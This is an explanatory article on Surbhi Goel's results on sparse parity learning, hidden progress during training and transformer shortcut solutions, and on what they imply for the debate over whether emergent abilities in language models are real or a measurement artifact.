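# What Surbhi Goel's parity and shortcut results imply for debates on emergence

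## Reports of sudden abilities in 2022 and the parity experiment

Surbhi Goel is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies machine learning theory. She was previously a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in New York. Schmidt Sciences' *Surbhi Goel*, the profile accompanying her 2025 AI2050 fellowship, lists OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute among her group's funders. In 2022 she co-wrote two papers about small neural networks on artificial tasks. They bear on a dispute over whether large language models, the much bigger programs behind chatbots, acquire new abilities suddenly and without warning as they grow.

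A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. The usual way to train one is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a small batch of examples and computes how quickly the error would change as each weight increased. The list of these rates is the gradient. SGD then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the whole process many thousands of times. Accuracy is the share of answers the network gets right. Loss is a finer measure of error that also reflects how far off or how uncertain each answer was.

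In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, scored near zero on a test of simple arithmetic at every size below 13 billion weights, then its score rose sharply. A long flat stretch followed by a rapid change is usually called a phase transition, whatever its cause.

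Each point on the 2022 reports' charts is a separate, fully trained model, and the horizontal axis is scale, meaning either the amount of computation used in training or the number of weights in the model. A single network of fixed size can also show jumps when its score is plotted against training time. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, recalls in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) that OpenAI's first GPT became able to judge the sentiment of a sentence partway through training, with a marked jump in its score. The two kinds of jump may have different explanations, and Goel's parity result is mainly about jumps over training time.

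Wei and colleagues knew that a model's size alone did not determine when an ability would appear. Google's PaLM, at 62 billion parameters, beat chance on 14 tasks where two larger models, LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion, did not. On six of the tasks with a jump, they also found that the loss improved in small models whose accuracy was still flat, which anticipates the 2023 argument that emergence is an artifact of measurement. But they thought the scoring method was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where partial credit is not the issue. They found few compelling explanations for why abilities emerge as they do.

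A month later, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) presented a case small enough to analyze in detail. Goel is one of the paper's six authors, who are listed alphabetically. The introduction cites the sudden abilities of language models as a motivation, but the experiments don't involve language.

### The sparse parity task

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) explain the task with a light bulb in their follow-up paper, *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*. A wall has n switches, and k of them control the bulb. Flipping any one of those k always changes the bulb's state, and the rest do nothing. A learner sees random settings of all the switches, each with the state of the bulb, and has to work out which k matter. In terms of bits, the learner must tell whether an even or odd number of k particular bits in an n-bit string are on, without being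 told which bits count. This is the sparse parity task ("sparse" because k is much smaller than n).

Parity is hard to learn because a partly correct guess scores no better than an entirely wrong one. With n = 50 positions and k = 3 of them hidden, there are 19,600 possible subsets. Suppose the hidden positions are 3, 17 and 41, and a learner guesses 3, 17 and 20. Its prediction is correct exactly when positions 20 and 41 match, which happens in half of random strings. All 19,599 wrong subsets score the same 50%, including those with no correct positions, so accuracy doesn't show whether a guess is close.

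The shortage is not one of information. With 25 random examples, the expected number of wrong subsets that fit every one of them is below one in a thousand. Finding the subset that fits is the expensive part. There is a proof that algorithms which learn from noisy averages over examples, a class that covers SGD under realistic noise, need a number of steps on the order of n^k, which is hardly better than trying every subset. (Ordinary linear algebra solves the task quickly when the labels are perfectly clean. Barak and colleagues' networks still learned with 49% of the labels flipped at random, so they were not secretly doing linear algebra.)

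### What the networks did

Barak and colleagues trained 15 main network configurations. Six had two layers, with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons in the hidden layer. Eight consisted of a single neuron with an unusual response curve, and the last multiplied k weighted sums of the input. They tried n of 10, 20 and 30, k of 2, 3 and 4, batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, and three ways of drawing the starting weights. They also tried four learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. For every combination of the other settings, at least 5 of 25 trials reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of these learning rates.

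A 20% success rate at the best of four settings is a low bar, but it is the minimum over a large grid, and nearly all runs succeeded with big enough batches. Three further configurations needed batches of at least 16. One of these, a small transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, also needed the Adam optimiser instead of plain SGD.

In almost every configuration, the error stayed at chance for most of the run and then fell quickly. The loss was flat over the same stretch, so measuring loss instead of accuracy would not have revealed any progress. The two exceptions were the two-layer networks with 100 and 1,000 neurons whose response curve was a power of the input. On the same task and with the same score, their error began to fall immediately and roughly linearly, and it fell faster as width and batch size grew. Barak and colleagues leave open why these networks have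 no plateau.

The timing of SGD's successes is evidence that it does not find the right subset by blind luck. A random search would also produce a flat curve followed by a sudden drop, because it shows no progress until it succeeds. But a search without memory is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so about 10,000 out of a million such searches should finish within the first hundredth of the average time. Barak and colleagues ran a million random trials and saw no lucky early finishes.

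The time to success also depended heavily on the random starting weights and much less on which examples came up during training, which is evidence against luck. If the networks were succeeding by luck, one a thousand times wider should succeed about a thousand times sooner, but networks up to three million neurons wide, over 1,000 runs per setting, showed no speed-up of that kind. For larger n, the number of steps also grew faster than the earlier trend, whereas exhaustive guessing would have followed it.

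### Where the signal comes from

If accuracy does not indicate when the network is close to a solution, SGD must get its direction from something else. Barak and colleagues find this direction in the gradient, and their warm-up argument can be worked through by hand.

If each bit is +1 or −1, the right answer is the product of the hidden bits. In an example with n = 5 and k = 2, the network is a single ReLU neuron, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. All five weights start at 1. The loss is the correlation loss, which is the negative of the product of the right answer and the output. For each weight, the gradient is then the average of −(right answer × that weight's input), counting only the strings whose bits have a positive sum, which are 16 of the 32 possible strings.

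For a hidden position, multiplying the right answer by that position's bit cancels the bit and leaves the other hidden bit. Strings with a positive sum have more +1s than −1s, so the remaining bit is more often +1 (11 of the 16 strings) than −1 (5 strings). The gradient is −(11 − 5)/32 = −0.1875. For an irrelevant position, no bit cancels, so the result is a product of three bits. That product is +1 in 7 of the 16 strings and −1 in 9, so the gradient is −(7 − 9)/32 = +0.0625.

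SGD moves against the gradient. The very first step therefore raises the two hidden weights, and lowers the other three by a third as much. The neuron's accuracy has told it nothing, and a single ReLU neuron cannot even compute parity, but the answer is already legible in which weights moved furthest. The difference in gradient size between relevant and irrelevant positions, here 0.125, is the Fourier gap. (The name comes from Fourier analysis of yes/no functions, where each of these averages is a coefficient.)

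This version of the argument needs k to be even. If k is odd and every weight starts at 1, these averages are all exactly zero, because strings with positive and negative sums mirror each other. In practical networks, bias terms, which are constants added to the sum, break this symmetry.

The gap between the relevant and irrelevant gradients shrinks fast as the problem grows. By the paper's formula, with n = 51 and k = 4, the relevant gradients have a size of about 0.0011 and the irrelevant ones about 0.00007. The ratio is larger than in the five-bit case, but both are so small that it would take millions of examples, with the weights held at their starting values, to tell them apart reliably despite sampling noise. The wait is long because SGD has to add up a small but consistent signal under a lot of noise.

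Barak and colleagues turned the idea into a full proof that two-layer ReLU networks can learn parity. The proof requires an even k, starting weights of plus or minus one, and batches on the order of n^k examples, so large that the hidden positions emerge in a single step. Their experiments succeeded under much looser conditions, even with one example per batch. They also found that the gap tended to grow during training in one kind of network. This growth would help explain why the experiments succeeded, but their theory does not capture it.

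### Why the error stays flat

The Fourier gap explains how the weights move toward the solution, but it does not by itself explain why the error stays high for so long while they do. To explain this delay, Barak and colleagues analysed an idealised network that splits the input into k equal blocks, with one hidden position in each, then takes a weighted sum within each block and multiplies the k sums together. They proved that for k of at least 3, under an idealised SGD with exact averages and infinitely small steps, the share of training time the network spends with error above 49% approaches 100% as the blocks get longer.

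The following figures are an illustration computed from the paper's equations, not experimental results from the paper. The example has three blocks of 10,000 inputs, and every weight starts at 1. The irrelevant weights stay at 1. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two, and since all three are equal, w grows at rate w². The solution is w(t) = 1/(1 − t), with time scaled so that the weight becomes infinite at t = 1.

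Within one block, the 9,999 irrelevant inputs add up to noise with a typical size of 100. The block's sum is certain to have the right sign only if this noise is smaller than w, which happens with probability p. If the noise is smaller than w in all three blocks, the network's answer is right. Otherwise it is right half the time, so the error rate is ½ − ½p³.

| Share of training time elapsed | Relevant weight | Error |
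|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 49.9998% |
| 90% | 10 | 49.97% |
| 97% | 33 | 49.1% |
| 99% | 100 | 34% |
| 99.5% | 200 | 6.5% |

Error stays above 49% for about 97% of training, and nearly all the visible learning happens in the last 3% or so. Halfway through, the relevant weight has doubled, which anyone inspecting the weights would notice, but the error has fallen by only about two parts in a million.

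The hidden progress is steady in that it never stalls or reverses, but it speeds up late. The weight takes nine tenths of the time to get from 1 to 10 and then rises sharply. Cubing p makes this late acceleration look abrupt. Barak later compared this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. Jump height improves smoothly with practice, while the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to almost certain over a short stretch.

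### Measuring progress without the answer

A progress measure is a number computed from a network's internals that tracks how near the network is to acquiring an ability. In a real training run, unlike in the illustration, nobody yet knows which weight to watch, so a useful progress measure can't depend on knowing that. Barak and colleagues propose the largest distance that any weight has moved since the start of training.

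The reasoning treats each weight as a random walk. Noise moves an irrelevant weight a typical distance that grows with the square root of the number of steps. A relevant weight gets the same noise plus a small constant push, which adds up in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose each step brings noise of size 1 and a push of 0.05. After 100 steps, the push has contributed 5 and the noise about 10, so the relevant weight does not stand out. After 10,000 steps, the push has contributed 500 and the noise about 100. By then, the weight that has moved farthest is almost certainly a relevant one, and one can measure how far it has moved without knowing which weights are relevant.

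This measure rose while the loss was on its plateau. It behaved visibly differently when the network trained on pure noise, so it does separate learning from drifting. It is less clear how much warning it gives. Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as something that predicts the time left until success, but they did not use this one to forecast when the error would drop, and they say that they did not try to characterise how it changes over time. They did show that the network was making progress that loss and accuracy did not reveal. Whether comparable measures exist for language models became a separate research question.

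They also acknowledge other limits. The task is synthetic, with uniformly random inputs and a single hidden rule. Their proofs do not cover small batches on ordinary two-layer networks, or the full range of starting weights, response curves and losses used in the experiments. The plateau theorem applies only to the idealised block network. They leave open whether natural tasks, such as those in language or programming, contain subtasks that resemble parity. Until that question is answered, the link between their networks and GPT-3's arithmetic is only an analogy.

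The 2022 experiments also mostly drew fresh examples at every step, so more training always meant more data. Edelman and colleagues separated training from data in 2023. In roughly 200,000 training runs, they used fixed datasets of 100 to a million examples and varied the width of a two-layer network from 10 to 100,000 neurons. Wide networks learned parities from datasets on which narrow ones failed. The researchers attribute this to the neurons' random starting weights, which let a few neurons learn from far fewer examples. A wider network has more of these neurons. Width thus worked as a kind of parallel search, which it had not done in 2022, when examples were unlimited.

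With the data held fixed, a larger model in the parity experiment has an ability that a smaller one lacks. This is the closest the parity work comes to Wei and colleagues' charts, but the idea that the same thing happens in language models is an inference from comparing the two papers. Chance also complicates the comparison. Near the boundary between success and failure, at some combinations of width and dataset size, only a fraction of the 50 runs succeeded, although the runs differed only by chance.

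## Shortcut solutions, 2022–2023: high scores without a general ability

In the parity experiment, the network was making progress while its scores stayed flat. Goel's other 2022 paper, written with four coauthors, is about the opposite problem, in which a network scores almost perfectly without having learned the general rule. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) asks how a transformer can carry out a step-by-step process when it has far fewer layers than the process has steps.

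### Many steps in a few layers

A finite automaton is a model of a step-by-step process that has a fixed set of states and reads a string of symbols one at a time. The current state and the next symbol determine the new state. For example, a coin is an automaton with two states, heads and tails, if the symbol 1 means "flip the coin" and 0 means "leave it alone". A coin that starts on heads shows heads whenever the number of 1s so far is even, so tracking it is a parity task. Unlike in sparse parity, every position matters, and training gives the network the correct answer after every symbol.

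The obvious method takes one step per symbol. Recurrent neural networks use this method. They read a symbol, update a memory, and apply the same rule to the next symbol. A transformer handles all the symbols at once in a fixed number of layers, so a 12-layer transformer cannot perform 100 steps in a row. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position collect information from earlier positions, and a small network then processes that information at each position.

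Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer doesn't need one step per instruction, because it can combine instructions without first working out the state. Suppose the string is 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0, where 1 means flip the coin and 0 means leave it. Two different instructions combine into a flip, and two identical ones into a leave. Combining neighbours turns the eight instructions into four (flip, leave, leave, flip), then two (flip, flip), then one (leave), so the coin ends as it started. This takes three rounds instead of eight steps. Doubling the length of the string adds only one round, so 100 symbols need seven.

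The same trick works for any finite automaton. Each instruction becomes a small table that lists the new state for every old state, and two consecutive tables combine into one. The number of layers therefore grows only with the logarithm of T, the number of steps. Liu and colleagues call a method a shortcut solution if its depth grows more slowly than T.

The coin has an even shorter shortcut, which needs just one layer. Since only the number of 1s matters, attention can count the 1s and the small network can take the remainder after division by 2.

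Counting can also work when the order of the instructions matters. One of the paper's examples is equivalent to a car on a circular road with four stops, where "drive" moves the car one stop forward and "U-turn" reverses its direction. The car's direction depends on whether the number of U-turns so far is even or odd. Each "drive" then counts as +1 or −1, and the remainder of the total after division by 4 gives the stop. A 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes shows that every finite automaton can be broken into simple components. Liu and colleagues used it to show that if these components are only counters and memory units, the number of layers need not grow with T. Tracking arbitrary shuffles of five objects falls outside this class and needs more layers for longer strings, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

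### What training found

The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. The networks saw at most about five million strings out of more than 10^30 possible ones, so they could not have memorised the answers. For every automaton, there was some depth at which the best of 20 runs predicted over 99% of the states correctly on new strings.

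The best of 20 is a generous measure, and typical runs were often much worse:

| Task | Layers | Best of 20 runs | Median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching nested brackets | 1 | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Coin | 2 | 99.8% | 83.0% |
| Coin | 8 | 99.7% | 84.9% |
| Shuffling five objects | 8 | 51.8% | 37.6% |
| Shuffling five objects | 13 | 99.3% | 91.2% |

A single layer is enough in theory for the coin, but the median single-layer run scored 56.4%, barely better than guessing. Training was also unstable. Runs that differed only in their seed, the random starting point, followed very different curves, and accuracy sometimes fell during training. The percentages measure accuracy on individual states, so 99% still means about one wrong state per 100-symbol string.

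### Count, then take the remainder

Liu and colleagues trained the coin networks on strings of 40 symbols, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. They then tested the networks on unfamiliar inputs by keeping the length at 40 and varying the share of 1s from 5% to 95%. Accuracy fell sharply as the share moved away from one half. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, stayed perfectly accurate throughout.

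Their explanation is that the transformer counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is even or odd. A standard network has no built-in remainder operation, so it has to learn from examples that 17 is odd and 18 is even. Its training therefore doesn't determine how it handles a count that never appeared in those examples.

Training strings contain 20 ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. A test string that is 95% ones contains 38, which is 5.7 standard deviations above the average. Fair coin flips produce 38 or more ones in 40 about once in 1.3 billion strings, so even five million training strings would almost certainly not contain a case like this. The LSTM doesn't need the total, because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even and switch when it reads a one.

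The measured errors fit this account, since accuracy fell as the number of 1s moved away from 20. Low counts caused more trouble than high ones, although every training string passes through low counts near its start. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network ties the count to the position, so that a count of 2 is familiar at position 4 but not at position 40. When they shifted the position numbers at random during training, accuracy on low counts improved a lot. They did not examine the internals of the coin networks to confirm the mechanism, so counting remains a hypothesis, though it predicts the errors well.

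Longer strings caused the same kind of failure. Liu and colleagues trained on strings of 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 128. A random string of 128 symbols has about 64 ones, more than a 40-symbol training string can contain. The transformer's accuracy dropped sharply beyond the trained length, while the LSTM again made no errors. Random position shifts helped here too, but the transformer still did not match the LSTM.

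Shortcuts can work in principle, since a transformer with a complete lookup table would get every string right up to the length it was built for. The failures come from partly learned shortcuts, and Liu and colleagues found a way to repair them. They had the transformer write down the state after each symbol and read it back before the next one, and they added a recency bias, which steers attention toward nearby symbols. With both changes, the transformer matched the LSTM on changed proportions and on longer strings. Writing down the states without the recency bias did not help on longer strings, probably because the network could keep counting instead of using them. The repair loses the shortcut's speed, because the transformer again takes one step per symbol.

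### Remembering one bit

In June 2023 the same five researchers turned from parity, which might seem too artificial to matter for language, to remembering the latest value of something, which almost any reading or programming task requires. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) used strings of 512 symbols that alternate between instructions and bits. "Write 1" stores a 1, "ignore 0" changes nothing, and after "read" the model has to produce the most recently written bit.

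In the training strings, 80% of the instructions were "ignore", with the rest split evenly between "write" and "read". The last write before a read was on average about ten instructions back, and the chance that it was more than 100 back was below 1 in 30,000. One set of test strings raised the share of "ignore" to 98%, which made such long gaps common. Another lowered it to 10%, which made writes much more frequent.

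The baseline was a six-layer transformer with 19 million weights. Once training had converged, it made no errors in more than 26,000 reads on strings like those in training. On both sets of unusual strings it made sporadic mistakes, which Liu and colleagues call attention glitches. The number of mistakes varied with the seed, and even with when during a run they tested it. An LSTM with 133,000 weights and a twentieth of the training made no errors on either set in any of 100 runs.

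The glitches also occurred in strings full of recent writes, so long distance alone can't explain them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the glitches may occur because attention spreads too thinly over a long string or settles firmly on the wrong write. Penalising spread-out attention during training cut the errors by about a factor of ten but did not eliminate them.

Scaling up did not reliably reduce errors. More training on the same kind of strings reduced errors on the sparse test but increased them on the dense one, and the error rate did not consistently rise or fall with network size. Adding the unusual strings to the training data worked far better, and 6 of 25 runs then showed no errors.

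The researchers also gave a version of the task to existing language models, the largest with 20 billion weights. In the story, Alice turns a light on or off and Bob eats a banana or an apple, and the task is to work out whether the light is on. Larger models did best, and those with roughly 10 billion weights or more could do it when given one worked example. Every model got worse as the story grew longer. Liu and colleagues describe the skill as emergent but not robust.

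### Whether an ability is present

That description is the most direct link between shortcuts and emergence in Goel's own work. In the abstract of her talk *Thinking fast with Transformers*, Goel (2023) also refers to the "emergent algorithmic reasoning capabilities" of transformers and ends with the brittleness of their shortcuts. Neither text discusses whether sudden jumps are an artifact of measurement, so any implication for that dispute is an inference.

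This suggests that whether a model "has" an ability depends on the test inputs as well as the scoring rule. With the same weights and scoring, the 19-million-weight transformer remembers one bit perfectly on one set of strings and unreliably on another. Partial credit would reveal little on the first set, where the answers are already right. A sudden rise on a benchmark could therefore mean that a model has learned a method that works for that kind of question, rather than the general skill the benchmark is named for. Liu and colleagues did not check whether this happened with any of the tasks on Wei and colleagues' charts.

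Adding one unusual test is not enough either. In the slides for *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues describe a transformer trained on a simpler one-bit memory task. They varied the share of "do nothing" symbols from 10% to 90% and tested 100,000 strings at each setting. The network made no errors, even on the string that seemed hardest (a single write followed only by "do nothing" symbols), but it still failed on longer strings.

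### State tracking in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually call this skill state tracking, and later work has found the 2022 shortcuts in language models. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), models trained to follow shuffled objects used one of two methods. Some combined the shuffles in groups, much as in Liu and colleagues' logarithmic construction. Others first checked whether the overall shuffle was even or odd, which rules out half the possible arrangements, and then combined the shuffles in groups to find the answer.

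The one-bit failures also have a theoretical explanation. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) proves that standard attention with fixed numerical precision cannot reliably pick out the most recent write when strings can be arbitrarily long. This is compatible with the earlier proof that a small transformer can do the task, because that proof lets precision grow with the length of the string. The transformer's design also matters. *PaTH Attention* (2025) introduces a different way of encoding positions that provably lets two layers solve the task almost without error up to any chosen length.

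Transformers can need many examples to learn a task even when the test strings resemble the training strings. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measured how many, using more than 200,000 training runs. Transformers largely learned a separate solution for each string length, whereas recurrent networks reused what they had learned at one length for the others. Models that shared more across lengths did better on lengths they had never seen. The number of examples needed also depended on the format of the training answers. To learn running sums modulo 5 on strings of up to 20 numbers, a transformer needed about 1,700 examples if it wrote out the intermediate sums after reading the string. It needed two million if it had to give each sum at the corresponding position in the string, as in Liu and colleagues' main experiments.

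The most detailed recent test is StateBench, from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026). Models must give the final values of variables after up to 64,000 updates. The researchers trained small models on sequences of 8 to 256 updates. Transformers with a modern position encoding stayed accurate up to roughly ten times the trained length, while those without position encoding failed on anything longer than they were trained on. Recurrent models stayed perfect at every length on all but the hardest kind of update, in which variables swap values. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports a similar advantage for recurrence and finds that enlarging an ordinary transformer does not help as much. The recurrent models in that study still approached chance on much longer strings.

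StateBench also shows that the wording of a test can greatly affect scores. Small pretrained models scored almost perfectly on the easiest updates in one text format, but close to chance when the same updates appeared as changes to spreadsheet cells.

The strongest models in the study were Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6. They did well when each update overwrote a variable with a new value, which is the flip-flop task with more variables and values. When updates added to a variable's current value, as in counting, or swapped two variables, their performance fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

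## The 2023 argument that emergence is a measurement artifact, tested against parity

Brittle shortcuts are one reason to distrust a sudden rise in a benchmark score. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (April 2023), the Stanford computer scientists Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave another reason, that the scoring rule can produce the rise. They disputed the claim that abilities appear both sharply and unpredictably as models grow. That claim matters for AI safety because it suggests that a larger model could acquire a dangerous skill without warning.

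### How a scoring rule bends a smooth curve

The argument assumes that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as models get larger. As an illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues write the loss as (N/c)^α, where N is the number of weights, c is a positive constant and α is negative. Each tenfold increase in size then shrinks the loss by the same factor, though the argument works for any smooth fall. The probability of getting a token right is p = e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.

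Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the score is exact match, which gives a point only if every token is right. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance of a point is p^L. A gentler score is token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. On average it is about L(1 − p), which is a straight line in p. For a ten-token answer, the two scores look like this:

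| Per-token accuracy | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 98% | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 80% to 98% cuts the expected number of wrong tokens from 2 to 0.2 and lifts exact match from about 11% to 82%. The larger earlier improvement, from 50% to 80%, raised exact match by only about 11 points.

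Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. In long addition, for instance, one wrong carry can make several digits wrong. They keep the assumption because the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

Small test sets make the jump look even sharper. A model with 50% per-token accuracy gets a ten-token answer entirely right about once in 1,024 attempts. On a 100-question test, it will score zero about nine times out of ten and appear to have no ability.

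Compounding can't explain jumps on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token. This was one reason Wei and colleagues doubted that scoring fully explained emergence. For these questions, Schaeffer and colleagues point to a different distortion: the usual score is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the right one from 49% to 51% therefore moves the score from 0 to 1. That explains a jump on one question. For the average over a whole test to jump, the model would have to start favoring the right option on many questions at about the same size, so this explanation assumes more than the compounding one does.

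### The three tests

The first test used four of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights. Schaeffer and colleagues gave them two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions, with two worked examples in each prompt. For answers of four or five digits, exact match jumped as model size increased. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model was above chance on exact match. Longer answers lowered exact match roughly geometrically and raised edit distance roughly linearly, as the formulas predict.

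Four models are little evidence for a claim about the shape of a curve. The largest has 26 times as many weights as the next largest, and there are no data for sizes in between.

Schaeffer and colleagues used BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks, for their second test. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand, over 92% of the cases appeared under two metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice score. That percentage would mean little if BIG-Bench scored nearly everything by those two, but Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the benchmark often applies several metrics to the same task, and that the jumps do not appear under the others.

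They then took tasks on which the multiple-choice scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored those tasks with the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the right answer, so lower is better.

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported them. One family of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the curve jumped. They got a similar effect by giving credit only when a network classified every handwritten character in a group correctly. This proves that a metric can create a jump, but the evidence that metrics did so in language models has to come from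 the first two tests.

Schaeffer and colleagues make a narrower claim than their title suggests. They argue that the emergent abilities reported so far are probably a mirage, and say explicitly that they are not claiming large language models cannot have such abilities. Elsewhere in the paper, they make the stronger claim that the choice of metric is "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities.

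### Smooth outputs and smooth weights

Smooth change also underlies the jump in the parity result, but it is in the weights. Schaeffer and colleagues find smooth change in the models' outputs, so anyone can reveal it by scoring the same answers another way.

A parity answer is a single bit, so L is 1 and errors cannot compound across tokens. Something like compounding does happen inside the idealised three-block network, which is reliably right only when all three block sums have the right sign. But the block sums are not part of the answer, so a scoring rule cannot give partial credit for them. The loss is a continuous metric, and in most of Barak and colleagues' networks it stayed flat and then dropped, just as accuracy stayed flat and then rose.

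A larger test set hardly helps either. Halfway through training in the three-block example, accuracy is about two in a million above chance. By the paper's equations, it would take about 60 billion test strings for that excess to equal one standard error, the typical size of the sampling noise. A few thousand questions are enough to reveal the weak model in the ten-token example because the usual score there is zero, so even a rare success is easy to notice. On parity, guessing is right half the time, and random variation in that score hides a tiny excess.

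Partial credit helps only slightly. One such score multiplies the network's raw output by the right answer (+1 or −1) and averages the results over many strings. Halfway through training, each of the three relevant weights is 2, so the true average is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, but the scores on individual strings have a spread of about 100 × 100 × 100, or one million. Detecting the 8 at the same standard takes about 16 billion strings, roughly a quarter as many as before.

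Parity is therefore a counterexample to one general statement in Schaeffer and colleagues' abstract, that continuous metrics produce smooth and predictable changes in performance. It doesn't contradict their formula, which assumes that per-token error falls smoothly, because parity doesn't meet that assumption. It also doesn't show that any particular jump in a language model would persist under a continuous metric. The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic looks like an artifact of the metric, since edit distance improved steadily across the four models.

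A curve's shape also depends on more than the metric, since two of Barak and colleagues' networks had no plateau on the same task with the same metric.

### Model size and training time

Schaeffer and colleagues, however, plot performance against model size, while the parity plateau appears over training time. A plateau over time could produce a jump over size if larger networks learned faster and every network trained for the same number of steps. Small networks would then stop training while still on the plateau, and large ones after leaving it. In the 2022 experiments, which used fresh examples throughout training, extra width sped up learning by diminishing amounts, so such a jump was unlikely among networks that were already wide.

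In their 2023 experiments, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on fixed datasets. At some dataset sizes, all 50 runs with a wide network succeeded and all 50 with a narrow one failed. Wider networks also needed fewer steps. A run counted as a success if its error on 10,000 test strings fell to 10% or less within 100,000 steps. This is a pass/fail score, so Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism applies to it too. The result is therefore better evidence that width affects the odds of learning than that the odds change abruptly as width increases.

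Edelman and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the chance that training picks up any trace of the hidden positions. The limit is roughly twice the product of the numbers of weights, steps and examples, divided by the number of possible subsets. The proof assumes worst-case noise in the gradients. Within the limit, one resource can substitute for another, so a network with twice as many weights could need only half the examples. The limit rises in proportion to each resource and contains no threshold. Because it is only an upper limit, it cannot be used to predict the size at which a network will start to succeed.

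They also tested their explanation that width helps because a wider network is more likely to include a few neurons with lucky starting weights. They trained a network of 100 neurons, kept only the five that ended up with the largest weights, and reset those weights to their starting values. When retrained alone, these five neurons learned quickly, while most random sets of five did not.

A simplified calculation shows how this kind of luck can produce a steep curve. Suppose each neuron has a one in 1,000 chance of a lucky start, and one lucky neuron is enough. The chance of success is then about 10% with 100 neurons, 63% with 1,000 and over 99.9% with 10,000. The chance rises smoothly with size, but each network either has a lucky neuron or lacks one, so averaging the error over many runs would give a smooth curve that doesn't match any single run.

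Adding data helped less reliably than adding width. In some settings, networks began to succeed as the dataset grew, then failed, then succeeded again on much larger datasets, so extrapolating from the smaller datasets would have been misleading. Edelman and colleagues do not try to explain this pattern, though they noticed that the turning points depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights a little at every training step.

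### A co-author's view

In his December 2023 post on Windows on Theory, Barak describes the mirage paper's finding and says that his own paper with Goel and the others "showed something similar". But he does not think this makes all emergent abilities a mirage.

His reason comes from the compounding that Schaeffer and colleagues describe and has nothing to do with parity. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, are chains of steps in which one mistake can ruin everything after it. In a chain of 100 independent steps, for example, raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of finishing correctly from 37% to 90%. Partial credit would make the improvement look smoother, but it is of little use to someone who needs the whole chain to be right.

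Barak's second point is that researchers often can't forecast a model's performance on a task because they don't know which simple steps the task consists of, particularly before any person or model has solved it. If they knew the steps, they could track the success rate on each one and multiply. Without knowing them, even researchers who can predict a model's loss precisely may not be able to predict which tasks it will be able to do that a model trained with a tenth of the computation can't. This is compatible with most of what Schaeffer and colleagues found. They showed that some jumps look smooth in hindsight under a suitable metric, but Barak doubts that anyone would know that metric in advance.

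This is Barak's opinion, and there is no basis for attributing it to Goel, who takes no side in the dispute in her papers on parity and shortcuts.

### Thresholds under continuous metrics

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) posed a more direct challenge. Du, Zeng and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained more than 30 language models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion weights. They plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against pre-training loss (the model's average error in predicting its training text) instead of model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores.

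On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, the three most heavily trained models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Two of those four benchmarks are sets of school math word problems, one in English and one in Chinese. The other two, MMLU and C-Eval, are collections of multiple-choice exam questions.

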